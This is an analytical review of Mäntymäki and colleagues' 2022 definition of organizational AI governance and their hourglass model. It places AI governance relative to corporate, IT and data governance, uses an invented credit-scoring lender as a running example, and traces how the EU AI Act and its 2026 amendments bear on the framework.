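# "Defining Organizational AI Governance" (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen, Birkstedt and Viljanen, 2022)

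## The definition and the gap it was meant to fill

Organizational AI governance is the set of rules, practices, processes and tools by which an organization steers its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The organization may be a bank that scores loan applications with a machine-learning model, or a hospital that buys diagnostic software. "AI governance" can also mean the laws, standards and international agreements through which states and other bodies try to shape the technology. In *Defining organizational AI governance*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) proposed a one-sentence definition of organizational AI governance and described how it relates to an organization's existing forms of governance.

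Matti Mäntymäki, Matti Minkkinen and Teemu Birkstedt work at the Turku School of Economics and Mika Viljanen at the Faculty of Law, both part of the University of Turku in Finland. The journal *AI and Ethics* received their manuscript on 9 December 2021, accepted it on 3 February 2022 and published it online on 24 February. The journal labels the seven-page article an opinion paper, and the university's publication database lists it as non-refereed. Mäntymäki and colleagues report no new data and describe no search procedure behind their review of earlier definitions, so their statement that few people had tried to define AI governance rests on their own knowledge of the literature.

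The research was part of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA), a project funded by the Finnish agency Business Finland. The project page, University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*, lists a budget of about €4.25 million and names Mäntymäki as principal investigator. The partners were two universities, five companies and the Finnish Tax Administration. According to University of Helsinki's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing*, the project aimed to develop governance practices for responsible AI in organizations and to find out how companies could sell those practices as products or services. The authors declare no conflict of interest, but the project's partners and aims help explain why they wanted a definition that practitioners could use.

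### Principles without procedures

Organizations in 2022 had plenty of AI ethics principles, meaning general commitments such as fairness, transparency and accountability. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) listed ten sets that existed by December 2017, including Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Seven of the ten dated from 2017. Most required that AI systems do no harm, respect human rights, and leave responsibility with the people who design or operate them. Winfield and Jirotka wrote that "principles are not practice" and saw little evidence that organizations were governing their AI well.

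If the bank commits itself to fair lending decisions, it still has several choices to make. Its data scientists need a measure of fairness before they can test anything, but researchers do not agree on one. The revised version of *AI Governance for Businesses* (Schneider, Abraham and Meske, 2020) notes that several definitions exist and that some may conflict. Someone must then choose whether to check the training data or the model's decisions. Schneider and colleagues favor checking mainly the model, because it makes the decisions and because biased data does not always produce an equally biased model. The bank must also settle how large a difference between groups of applicants it will tolerate, and who may switch the system off.

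Mäntymäki and colleagues place their paper in what Georgieva and her colleagues had called the "third wave" of scholarship on ethical AI, which focuses on turning principles into practice. They also cite the remark by Butcher and Beridze (2019), in *What is the State of Artificial Intelligence Governance Globally?*, that AI governance is "an unorganized area". Butcher and Beridze were describing the many parties trying to influence AI governance worldwide. Mäntymäki and colleagues apply the remark to governance within organizations, arguing that scholars had not worked out how AI governance fits with corporate, IT and data governance. They think a concise definition would let researchers and practitioners identify the parts of the problem. This aim is modest but reasonable, since a definition can show the bank which matters need attention but cannot supply its fairness threshold.

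### What earlier definitions left out

Some of the definitions that Mäntymäki and colleagues review address governance at the level of society. They quote Butcher and Beridze, who define AI governance as the various "tools, solutions, and levers" that affect how people develop and apply AI, a description broad enough to include a research subsidy or a newspaper campaign. Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, defined digital governance, which is broader than AI governance, as the practice of "establishing and implementing policies, procedures, and standards" for the infosphere, his word for the space where online and offline life merge. Gahnberg (2021), in *What rules?*, used the textbook idea of an AI system as an artificial agent and defined governance as commonly recognized rules that "define, constrain, and shape expectations" about four properties of the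 agent: its measure of success, its environment, the actions open to it and the information it receives.

Mäntymäki and colleagues object that these conceptions do not explain how an organization should govern its AI systems. The objection is sound against Butcher and Beridze but less fair to Floridi and Gahnberg. Floridi's own example of digital governance is a government agency or a company that controls how its staff handle data and sets up procedures for decisions and accountability. Gahnberg holds that private actors can write the rules as well as states. The examples include a poker website's ban on playing with AI help and Twitter's limits on what automated accounts may do. Gahnberg differs from Mäntymäki and colleagues more in purpose than in scale. Gahnberg studies rules as a social fact and calls that study "neither normative nor prescriptive", while Mäntymäki and colleagues want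 a definition that guides action.

The 2022 definition builds on one that Schneider and colleagues had written for companies. They define AI governance for business as "the structure of rules, practices, and processes" that a company uses to ensure that its AI technology "sustains and extends the organisation's strategies and objectives". They had found a literature full of work on ethics and public policy and wanted to give companies something on profit and efficiency. Mäntymäki and colleagues call the concept a promising starting point but object that it largely omits ethical and regulatory questions.

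The objection holds for Schneider and colleagues' definition, but only partly for their paper. The paper lists compliance monitoring among the six parts of AI governance and describes procedures meant to keep AI systems within the law and within company policy on fairness, explainability and safety. The definition leaves all of this out, so it gives no sign that AI governance involves law or ethics.

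Winfield and Jirotka had the opposite emphasis. They defined ethical governance as "a set of processes, procedures, cultures and values" to ensure "the highest standards of behaviour". Mäntymäki et al. find the list of elements instructive but the goal underdefined, since an organization cannot tell from it which standards are the highest. Winfield and Jirotka's five recommendations do give the goal some content. An organization should publish a code of conduct and protect whistleblowers, train all its staff in ethics, assess the ethical risks of every new product, be open about how it does these things, and sincerely value them. These recommendations describe a well-run organization but do not give the bank a test that its lending model has to pass, so the criticism still partly holds.

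The work closest in subject, *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021), surveys how managers, workers, investors and six groups of outside actors can influence a corporation's AI activities. It defines corporate governance and divides the life of an AI system into phases, but it does not explicitly define AI governance. It focuses mainly on Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. Mäntymäki and colleagues wanted to include smaller organizations that use AI but lack those companies' influence over how the technology develops.

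Their last complaint is that no earlier account explains the role of technologies that help people govern AI, such as software that detects bias and methods of explainable AI, which show why a model produced a certain output. This is true of the earlier definitions but too strong as a description of the earlier papers, because Schneider and colleagues say in their introduction that technical advances open up new ways of governing AI, and they discuss model testing as part of governance.

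### The 2022 definition, clause by clause

Mäntymäki and colleagues define AI governance as "a system of rules, practices, processes, and technological tools". An organization employs this system to ensure that its use of AI "aligns with" its own strategies, objectives and values. The system must also ensure that this use "fulfills legal requirements" and that it "meets principles of ethical AI followed by the organization".

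The authors acknowledge that they drew on the wording of Schneider and colleagues, and a comparison shows how much of it they kept.

| Part of the definition | Schneider and colleagues | Mäntymäki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What AI governance is | A "structure" | A "system" |
| Elements | Rules, practices, processes | Rules, practices, processes, technological tools |
| Object of governance | The organization's AI technology | The organization's use of AI technologies |
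| Relation to strategy | "Sustains and extends" strategies and objectives | "Aligns with" strategies, objectives and values |
| Law | Not in the definition | "Fulfills legal requirements" |
| Ethics | Not in the definition | "Meets principles of ethical AI" that the organization follows |

The word "system" means that the elements should work together as a functional whole. The authors add that a system can include structural arrangements such as an ethical review board. They also say that seeing the whole helps an organization find synergies, for instance between bias testing and participatory design, in which the people an AI system affects help design it. In the bank, a bias test would be a tool outside any system if nobody read its results, but it becomes part of one when the results go to a board that can delay the model's release.

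Mäntymäki and colleagues describe the four kinds of element together, as methods of regulating behavior that keep it within acceptable limits and make desirable behavior possible. They do not define each kind separately. The bank might have all four: a rule that no lending model goes live without approval, a process by which staff apply for that approval, a practice among its data scientists of reviewing each other's work, and a tool that compares error rates across groups of applicants. The authors included tools to show that AI governance has technological as well as human components.

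"Use" has an unusually broad sense here. It covers "all engagement with AI technologies in the organization's operations", from defining a use case, through design and maintenance, to disposal. A company that builds its own models therefore "uses" AI while it is still designing them. A bank that buys a finished model also falls under the definition before the purchase, when it decides what the model is for. Cihon and colleagues give a good reason for this breadth. They argue that a governance measure has no effect on any actual system unless it affects at least one phase of an AI system's life cycle. Their four phases are research and design, testing, putting the system into production, and operating and monitoring it. "Defining Organizational AI Governance" extends this range by explicitly including disposal.

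The alignments are the main addition. Mäntymäki and colleagues regard alignment with the organization's own strategy as necessary but not sufficient for AI governance, because the organization also faces demands from its environment. The legal and ethical alignments cover those demands. In explaining the legal clause, they name no particular statute, not even the EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Their reason for separating law from ethics can be reconstructed from Floridi, who calls legal compliance "necessary but insufficient". On his account, law separates permitted actions from forbidden ones but does not identify the best of the permitted ones. He assigns that role to soft ethics, which concerns what an organization ought to do beyond existing regulation.

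A smaller change is that "aligns with" replaces "sustains and extends". Schneider and colleagues expect AI to advance the company's strategy. The 2022 definition requires only that the use of AI be consistent with the organization's strategy, a condition that a public agency or a charity can meet as easily as a business. Mäntymäki's (2022) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *Defining organizational AI governance*, describes the definition as suited to organizations of all sizes.

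### Objections to the wording

The following objections come from a close reading of the definition, not from published criticism of it. They concern the phrase "followed by the organization", the verb "ensure", and the lack of any order among the alignments.

An organization chooses which ethical principles it follows, and it may choose weak ones. If one bank adopts a demanding principle of fairness and sometimes falls short of it, while another promises only to "consider" fairness and always does, then on a literal reading only the second satisfies the ethical clause. A bank with no principles would have nothing to violate. The word "followed" is also ambiguous, since it could mean either adopted or acted on. If it means acted on, the clause is nearly a tautology, because an organization's conduct always meets the principles it acts on.

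Cihon and colleagues had already mentioned the concern that published principles may only make a company appear to serve the public interest, and Winfield and Jirotka had warned against ethical governance as a "smokescreen" for what a company really values, such as returns to shareholders. Under the 2022 definition, a company that publishes strong principles and ignores them fails the ethical clause, but the definition has no comparable safeguard against principles that were weak from the start.

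The legal clause limits the damage, because a bank that leaves fairness out of its code of ethics must still obey a ban on discrimination. How much protection this gives depends on the law. Floridi makes the related point that soft ethics works best where regulation is already morally good, and that relying on it alone would be a mistake where governments or companies disregard human rights.

Tying the clause to the organization's own principles has some merit. Mäntymäki and colleagues wanted a definition for both private companies and public bodies, and they observe that regulation and stakeholders differ between sectors. A fixed list of principles would have suited some of these organizations badly. One could also argue that a definition of governance need not be a definition of good governance, since a badly run company still has corporate governance. That argument only partly defends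 their definition, because they call it "essentially normative" and intend it to guide organizations toward effective AI governance. Such guidance ought to include some minimum for the principles themselves, and the definition has none beyond the law.

"Ensure" can describe an aim or a result. If it describes a result, the bank stops having AI governance as soon as one of its models breaks a law, and failed AI governance becomes a contradiction in terms. The result may also be technically unachievable. Schneider and colleagues note that guarantees of AI performance are largely statistical, and Winfield and Jirotka point out that a system that keeps learning changes its behavior, so an earlier verification may no longer hold. If "ensure" describes an aim, the definition is workable but easy to satisfy, because even a policy that nobody reads can have the right aim.

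The definition is better read as stating what governance aims to do. Mäntymäki et al. describe "effective AI governance" as something organizations have yet to implement, and "effective" would be redundant if governance were effective by definition. Read this way, the definition doesn't distinguish serious efforts from those that exist only on paper. Mäntymäki et al. assign part of that task to AI auditing, which would check that appropriate governance mechanisms are in place and which they list among the next steps for the field.

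Conflicts between the alignments are harder to resolve from the text. Suppose the bank can choose between an opaque lending model that predicts defaults more accurately and a less accurate one whose every decision staff can explain to the applicant. The bank's strategy favors the first model, and its principle of transparency favors the second. The law may not settle the choice, because lawyers can disagree about what it requires. Cihon and colleagues cite such a dispute over the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Goodman and Flaxman argue that the regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and Wachter and her co-authors argue that it does not.

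Mäntymäki and colleagues foresee such cases. They write that the alignments may set differing requirements for AI technology and that organizations should carefully consider any trade-offs, but they do not rank the alignments. Because the definition joins the alignments with "and", a bank that gives up some transparency for accuracy seems to fall short of it, however carefully it has weighed the matter. The definition's choice of verbs may resolve this problem. Use of AI "aligns with" strategy, which can be a matter of degree, but it "fulfills" legal requirements, which sounds like a condition that a bank either satisfies or does not. On this reading, the law sets limits, and the organization balances its strategy and its principles within them. Floridi's account of soft ethics as ethics that begins after compliance would also support putting the law first. However, the ethical clause uses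 the verb "meets", which sounds as strict as "fulfills", and Mäntymäki and colleagues never say that an organization may trade away its principles.

The definition also does not settle who should make the trade-off. Schneider and colleagues count "defining of how and who makes decisions" among the six parts of AI governance, but Mäntymäki and colleagues did not include this part in their definition. They call a concise definition only the first step and write that a framework of processes, mechanisms and structures is needed to complete it. They proposed such a framework in June of the same year (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*). In the February paper, who decides comes up mainly through IT governance, which scholars define by the allocation of decision rights.

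## How AI governance relates to corporate, IT and data governance

Mäntymäki and colleagues relate AI governance to three older kinds of governance: corporate, IT and data governance. In their diagram, AI governance lies entirely inside both corporate and IT governance and partly overlaps data governance.

Corporate governance, as the overarching structure of an organization, includes AI governance. AI systems are IT systems "with particular capabilities", so IT governance mechanisms apply to them. Data governance overlaps with AI governance because AI systems take in and produce data. The overlap is partial, since models and algorithms may fall outside data governance as most people understand it.

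Mäntymäki and colleagues include the diagram because they think effective AI governance should be "parsimonious", meaning that it builds on the governance an organization already has and avoids duplicating processes. For example, a bank with a committee that approves new software should not need a second committee to ask the same questions about software that contains an AI model.

### What each area contributes

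Mäntymäki and colleagues take their definition of corporate governance from Solomon's *Corporate Governance and Accountability* (2020). Solomon describes a "system of checks and balances", inside and outside a company, that makes it accountable to all its stakeholders and socially responsible in all its business. This system includes legal compliance and codes of conduct that go further than the law. Mäntymäki and colleagues see these codes as the link to AI governance, because both regulate how an organization's people behave. They say accountability matters more for AI than for traditional IT, since AI systems operate at larger scale and with more autonomy. Their example is finance, where automated decisions can have far-reaching effects on individuals.

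The word "corporate" does not fit some organizations well. The Finnish Tax Administration, a partner in the project behind the paper, has no shareholders, for example. Mäntymäki and colleagues argue that similar governance issues still arise in every sector. For a public body, the outermost area of the diagram represents its overall governance.

Weill and Ross, in *IT Governance* (2004), define IT governance as a framework of decision rights and accountability that encourages "desirable behavior" in the use of IT. They divide the decisions into five connected domains: IT principles, architecture, infrastructure, the needs of business applications, and investment. Gregory and colleagues (2018) instead ask three questions: what an organization governs (the IT activities and products that must fit its strategy), whom it governs (the people it holds accountable) and how it governs (the mechanisms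 it uses). Mäntymäki and colleagues say that both schemes also apply to AI, but they do not work through either one. They leave it to later research to find the domains in which AI raises new questions.

Their account of data governance comes from Abraham, Schneider and vom Brocke (2019). Abraham and Schneider also co-wrote *AI Governance for Businesses*. In their account, data governance has six elements:

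- It is a joint effort across departments.
- It gives data management a formal structure.
- It treats data as a strategic asset.
- It allocates decision rights and accountability for data.
- It sets policies, standards and procedures.
- It monitors whether people follow them.

AI systems need data to learn and operate, so an organization that neglects its data cannot govern its AI well. Mäntymäki and colleagues cite Doneda and Almeida's argument that governing datasets is one of the most fundamental ways to govern algorithms, but they consider data governance insufficient on its own because data are only one element of an algorithmic system. For instance, when a bank chooses the score below which it refuses a loan, it is making a decision about the system rather than its data.

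### An invented example: a lender's credit-scoring system

Suppose a mid-sized lender plans to score loan applicants with a machine-learning model. The paper does not discuss this case, so the assignment of the lender's decisions is this report's own application of the paper's scheme.

| Decision | Area | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk of bad loans and of unfair refusals the lender will accept (its risk appetite) | Corporate governance | The board |
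| Whether the model runs inside the existing loan software or as a separate service (system architecture) | IT governance | The head of IT |
| Whether past repayment records are complete and accurate enough to train on (quality of training data) | Data governance | The owner of the loan data |
| How often to compare refusals across groups, and when to suspend the model (monitoring for bias) | AI governance | The model's owner, with a review board |

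Suppose the repayment records pass every check, but six months after launch the model rejects 30% of applicants from one group and 18% from another group with similar repayment histories. Data quality checks would miss this because each record is correct, and ordinary IT monitoring would miss it because the system is running as designed. The lender needs a routine for reviewing the model's decisions.

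That routine depends on the other areas of governance. The lender can compare groups only if it has data on who belongs to them and its data policies let staff use that data for this purpose. Someone must also judge whether a gap of 12 percentage points is tolerable, which depends on the board's risk appetite.

The table therefore shows where each decision would normally start, but a decision can belong to more than one type of governance. Under the 2022 definition, all four decisions are part of AI governance because each helps bring the lender's use of AI into line with its strategy, the law or its principles. The lender can make three of them through bodies it already has, and needs something new only to monitor for bias. Mäntymäki et al. had this kind of reuse of existing structures in mind.

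### A subset that still needs its own tools

Mäntymäki and colleagues call AI governance a subset of IT governance. They also write that because AI systems learn and change, organizations should at first treat them as "special cases of IT systems" that need distinct governance tools. As AI governance matures, they add, it "may eventually be subsumed under IT governance", which had not yet happened. It is unclear what this would change, since they already call AI governance a subset of IT governance.

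The two statements are compatible if one concerns subject matter and the other concerns practice. AI systems are a kind of IT system, so IT governance already covers them in subject matter. An organization may still govern them with separate tools and committees, which it could later merge with those for the rest of its IT. The authors probably mean this, but it doesn't fit everything they write. They justify the diagram partly by saying that mechanisms under IT governance govern AI systems, which is a statement about practice.

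AI governance and IT governance also differ in their aims. Gregory and colleagues define IT governance by its alignment with an organization's strategy and objectives and do not mention law or ethics, while the 2022 definition of AI governance includes both. Weill and Ross's "desirable behavior" leaves room for ethics, but somebody has to decide which behavior is desirable, and the paper's scheme leaves that decision to corporate governance. The diagram is therefore more convincing as a classification of systems than of aims. For example, a lender could approve every technical part of the scoring system through its IT governance without anyone asking whether the system's refusals are fair.

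### How IT governance frameworks treat AI

In April 2022, two months after the paper appeared, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations*. Their committees for IT governance and for AI prepared it together, and it belongs to their "Governance of IT" series. According to *Governance of AI by organisations*, by the law firm CMS, conventional IT governance had trouble with some of the problems AI caused, but the drafters treated AI governance as an extension of IT governance because AI is technically based on IT. Mäntymäki and colleagues place AI governance in a similar position.

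The standard's main audience, however, is the governing body, such as a company's board. Under the standard, this body is accountable for everything the organization does, including decisions made through AI, and cannot delegate that accountability. The governing body should assess the intended use of AI as part of the organization's risk appetite, while managers choose the specific systems. The standard therefore supports the diagram's placement of AI governance inside corporate governance as well as IT governance.

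ISO/IEC also support the idea of special cases. They distinguish AI from other IT by its ability to automate decisions, its use of data analysis instead of explicit human-coded logic, and its capacity to adapt in ways that nobody coded or necessarily foresaw. They warn that an organization's existing governance may no longer be fit for purpose once it uses AI. In one of their examples, a colleague would understand the instruction "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", but it is too imprecise for an AI system to carry out correctly. Yet they also list failing to include AI in existing governance as a mistake.

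The IT governance committee has kept to this middle position. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 40's *SC 40 Business Plan 2025* (2025) calls for guidance that is "not siloed" by technology but covers a technology's specific implications where relevant. The committee is seeking another joint project with the AI committee, on human oversight of AI.

In a doctoral thesis from São Paulo, *Assessment of the Relationship Between Information Technology Governance and Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Stefani (2025) adapts the 2022 diagram and argues that IT governance should incorporate AI governance because AI is software. The thesis examines COBIT 2019, a widely used IT governance framework published by ISACA, an international association for professionals in IT audit, risk and governance. COBIT 2019 has 40 objectives, five of which concern governance and the rest management. Stefani compared the text of those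 five with definitions of 15 AI principles, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight.

The comparison used cosine similarity. A language model turns each text into a vector, and the score is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. Stefani's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.49. Of the 75 pairs, 66 fell below 0.293, a cutoff Stefani set where the sorted scores began to rise steeply. The best match was between human oversight and the objective on engaging stakeholders. Fairness scored only 0.19 against the objective on setting up a governance framework.

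Stefani concludes that COBIT 2019 covers AI principles only partially. The scores are weak evidence for this because they measure how similar the wording is. Security scored about zero against three of the five objectives, although COBIT covers security elsewhere in the framework. Stefani then added fairness to the objective on the governance framework, and its score rose from 0.19 to 0.45. The new text repeats most of the definition of fairness, so some rise was expected. Most of the 27 respondents who evaluated the change approved of it, but no organization has tried it. The thesis establishes that COBIT's governance objectives hardly mention the ethical concerns people associate with AI, but no one has tested whether mentioning them would help organizations govern AI better.

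ISACA itself sees less need for new text. According to its article *The Framework to Manage Frameworks*, COBIT's "design factors", which adapt the framework to a particular enterprise, already let an organization fold AI into its existing governance. The article's motto, "extend, don't duplicate", is close to Mäntymäki and colleagues' argument for parsimony. ISACA has an obvious interest in COBIT's continued use, and it is not independent of the international standards because it contributes heavily to the IT governance work of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 40. ISACA and the standards agree that AI belongs within IT governance, but this is mostly the view of people who already work in that field.

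### Separate committees in practice

In *Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms*, Beulen and Dans (2026) examine AI governance from the perspective of Chief Data Officers, the executives responsible for an organization's data. They interviewed 23 Chief Data Officers or people in equivalent positions between February and April 2025. In September 2025 they held a workshop with 31 European Chief Data Officers on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no human involvement.

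Beulen and Dans write in their literature review that most organizations keep their data and AI steering committees as separate "silos", perhaps with some shared members. They give no figures for this. They also argue that a data committee cannot simply take on AI, because AI requires different expertise, additional responsibilities and sustained attention.

One of Beulen and Dans's interviewees reported that an AI committee typically follows a data committee, and another compared its setup to that of an IT architecture committee. Two interviewees suggested combining the AI and data committees over time, which Beulen and Dans also recommend for the future. Some interviewees doubted AI committees in general, fearing that they would be slow and bureaucratic or would not suit organizations with revenue below €250 million.

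Twelve of the 23 interviewees saw parallels between owning data and owning a model. A model's owner oversees its development, validation and maintenance. The interviewees agreed that this role, like the data owner's, belongs in the business. These answers suggest that AI and data governance overlap substantially in practice.

They also point away from the future that Mäntymäki and colleagues considered, in which IT governance absorbs AI governance, and towards a merger with data governance. The evidence for this merger is thin, however, because it comes from only two of the 23 interviewees, all of whom Beulen and Dans recruited from their own professional network. Chief Data Officers are also likely to notice the connection with data first, and a sample of Chief Information Officers might have named the IT committee instead. The questionnaire included questions about how AI governance relates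 to data, IT and corporate governance, but the article does not report the answers.

Beulen and Dans conclude that organizations need the same governance mechanisms for AI agents, applied more rigorously, along with stronger software tools. Workshop participants rated five measures for governing agents on a scale from 1 to 7. Greater involvement of the business came first, with an average of 5.8, followed by more work on overseeing models and data (5.4) and greater awareness of AI (5.2). These ratings suggest that agents are not a matter for the IT department alone. IT governance can accommodate them only if the business has a large part in the decisions. It would have one under Weill and Ross's approach, which allocates decision rights across the whole organization.

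### Governance by AI

The 2022 diagram covers the governance of AI but not governance by AI. Mäntymäki and colleagues mention Hickman and Petrin's argument that AI may increasingly do the governing, but leave this to future research.

Using AI for governance is hard to separate from governing AI. If the invented lender used a second AI system to monitor the scoring model and suspend it when refusals became too uneven, the second system would be one of the "technological tools" in the 2022 definition. As an AI system in use, it would also need governance. The workshop participants were divided about such tools, rating the use of AI for AI governance from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.5. One of Beulen and Dans's interviewees wanted to avoid human involvement as far as possible because it raises costs. Another thought that everyone who interacts with an AI system should be able to reverse its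 decisions.

ISO/IEC describe governance as "done by humans" and tell governing bodies not to attribute responsibility to an AI system. On that view, the lender may automate the monitoring, but its board remains accountable for what the monitoring system does.

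## The hourglass model and the EU AI Act

Mäntymäki and colleagues' 2022 definition requires an organization's use of AI to fulfill "legal requirements", but their paper does not name the EU AI Act or cite the proposal for it. The only works it cites on European rules are other scholars' articles about the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU's ethics guidelines for AI.

Mäntymäki and colleagues present the hourglass model in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, which they posted in June 2022 and revised in February 2023. They designed the framework partly to help organizations prepare for the EU AI Act. The June 2022 version left the detailed list of governance processes to a website, while the revised version has an appendix of 67 numbered tasks, T1 to T67.

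### The three layers

In the model, requirements from outside an organization pass through it into its AI systems, like sand through the neck of an hourglass. The organization is the neck because it has to translate general requirements into procedures. Mäntymäki and colleagues argue that laws and ethical principles do not lead to responsible AI without this translation.

The top, environmental layer holds three kinds of requirement, roughly from most to least binding. The first is hard law, which includes the AI Act and the data protection and sector rules that applied to AI before it. The second is principles and guidelines, which are forms of self-regulation. A review by Jobin and co-authors found these converging on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy, but Mäntymäki and colleagues still consider many of them ill-defined and potentially contradictory.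 The third is pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors. Mäntymäki and colleagues had little to build on here because they found no studies of public awareness of AI governance. This layer supplies the content of the definition's legal and ethical clauses.

The organizational layer has two themes. For strategic alignment, managers write a strategy for AI, fit it to the organization's wider strategy, and provide the staff training and other resources it needs. For value alignment, they state the organization's values and AI ethics principles, decide how much regulatory, reputational and other risk to tolerate, and consider how its AI systems affect stakeholders. Through this work, managers put the strategic and ethical clauses of the definition into practice.

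The legal clause has no theme of its own at this level. Law appears mainly as "regulatory" risk, which an organization may tolerate to some degree. Tolerating risk is a weaker standard than the definition's "fulfills", and it fits poorly with the authors' remark that their processes presuppose the lawful use of AI. Most of the legal work takes place in the AI system layer, where developers and system owners put all three clauses into practice. The examples in the table apply the layer's eight components to the invented lender's credit-scoring model.

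| Component | Tasks | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | T1–T16 | Enter the model in a register of all the lender's AI systems (T1) |
| Algorithms | T17–T30 | Set targets that the algorithm must meet before launch (T21) |
| Data operations | T31–T39 | Check that the lender may use past repayment records (T31) |
| Risk and impacts | T40–T48 | Check the model's decisions for unlawful discrimination (T43) |
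| Transparency, explainability and contestability | T49–T53 | Give refused applicants a way to contest the decision (T50) |
| Accountability and ownership | T54–T56 | Name an owner for the system (T55) |
| Development and operations | T57–T59 | Connect AI governance with the lender's other governance (T59) |
| Compliance | T60–T67 | Have the legal department assess the model before launch (T65) |

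Mäntymäki and colleagues map the tasks onto the OECD's four-stage AI system life cycle. Six components have tasks from design to monitoring. For data, the lender would choose quality metrics and plan its monitoring before launch (T35, T36), then monitor the data and carry out periodic "health checks" after launch (T38, T39). Accountability and development work come mostly at the start, because the lender has to assign roles and set up workflows before it can do the rest.

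The tasks also set out who makes decisions, which the definition left open. A Head of AI oversees all AI development and operations, each system has an owner who approves its launch, and each algorithm has an owner too. If the lender had to choose between an accurate but opaque model and a more explainable one, the decision would be largely the system owner's.

The owner usually tests whether something aligns with "the organization's values and risk tolerance", a phrase that recurs throughout the appendix. Mäntymäki and colleagues describe the framework as "value-agnostic", although they intend it to support fair and accountable systems. The framework therefore has the same problem with weak principles as the definition. A lender that tolerates very uneven refusals could complete most of the tasks with an unfair model.

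Task T43 sets a firmer limit by requiring the lender to check the model's outputs against non-discrimination law. This check still takes judgment, because under the Finnish law that Mäntymäki and colleagues use as their example, different treatment can be lawful if it has an acceptable aim and proportionate means.

### Flows between the layers

Requirements move down the hourglass as the organization processes them and then implements them in its AI systems. Information moves up, so that managers keep an overview of all the systems they are responsible for. The organization can also try to influence regulators and stakeholders, which is called "communication and engagement" in the model. The model's environment consists of forces that an organization cannot directly influence, so this presumably means indirect influence, such as a lender's reply to a public consultation.

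Another arrow runs directly from the environment to AI systems. Mäntymäki and colleagues add it because many legal and ethical requirements, such as those for documentation, directly concern the systems. The arrow fits the metaphor poorly, since sand cannot bypass the neck of an hourglass. Employees still have to write the documents, so it is also easy to misread the arrow as bypassing the organization. It makes most sense as showing that some requirements are specific enough to need little interpretation. Managers have to interpret a principle of fairness before anyone can apply it, but a legal list of required documents can go to the development team almost unchanged.

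### How the authors developed and tested the model

Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the model with companies that use AI or advise on it, within the same AIGA project that produced the definition. They report that they "tested it with a large Finnish financial sector company". They disclose little else about the test, and do not state which AI systems it covered, how long it lasted, what would have counted as failure, or whether the company governed its AI better afterwards. The sentence is the same in both versions of the paper, so readers cannot tell whether the company tried the 67 tasks in their published form. The test shows that a large financial firm was willing to work with the model, but it is not evidence that the model is effective.

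The authors also cross-checked "each element" of the framework against the relevant sections of the AI Act proposal. They publish no table matching tasks to articles and mention no changes resulting from the check. Because they started from the framework, they could find tasks that conflicted with the proposal but could easily miss duties in the proposal that no task covered.

The appendix appears to omit some duties in the Commission's proposal. The proposal had rules on human oversight of a running system, cybersecurity, and reporting serious incidents to an authority, but none of the 67 tasks is devoted to any of these. An organization could cover them under the general compliance tasks, but only if its lawyers noticed them.

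Mäntymäki and colleagues give two reasons for choosing EU law. The EU had been developing AI policy since 2018, and they judged the result more advanced than legislation in the United States or the state-led system in China. They also expected that other regions might adopt compatible rules, which would leave organizations that followed EU law well placed elsewhere. The first reason was sound in 2022, when the EU had a detailed proposal to check against. They offer no evidence for the second, which is a forecast.

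### From the proposal to the law in force

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, more than a year after the authors revised their paper. The final law differs from the 2021 proposal in ways that affect the hourglass model. For example, it adds separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks.

The 67 tasks allow for algorithms an organization buys from a vendor. If it cannot inspect such an algorithm, it should review whatever documents it has and decide whether the risk is acceptable (T27). However, none of the tasks involves obtaining more information from the vendor. Under the amended Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model that forms part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the supplier will give. A lender that built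 its scoring system on such a model would therefore have to negotiate a contract with the supplier, a step the hourglass model does not include.

Task T42 of the model already included a fundamental rights assessment in February 2023, before the Act was adopted. The proposal had no such duty, but the adopted Act requires certain organizations, including those that use AI to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

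The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

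| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, first prohibitions and rules on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules; enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
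| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Providers whose general-purpose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* by the law firm Kennedys. The lender has until 2 December 2027 because credit assessment is among the Annex III uses for which the EU postponed the rules, according to the National Law Review.

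The lender might avoid the high-risk duties for longer by putting its scoring model into service before that date, because the duties would then apply only once it significantly changes the model's design. It would need to know which updates count as significant, so version control (T14) would matter legally as well as technically. The rule also gives the lender a reason to launch early and to put off redesigning the model, even where a redesign would make it fairer. Public authorities must bring high-risk systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if they haven't significantly changed the design.

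Another part of the Omnibus could help the lender now. Its bias checks require data on group membership, which is sensitive personal data when it concerns characteristics such as ethnicity or health. The amended Act allows providers and deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

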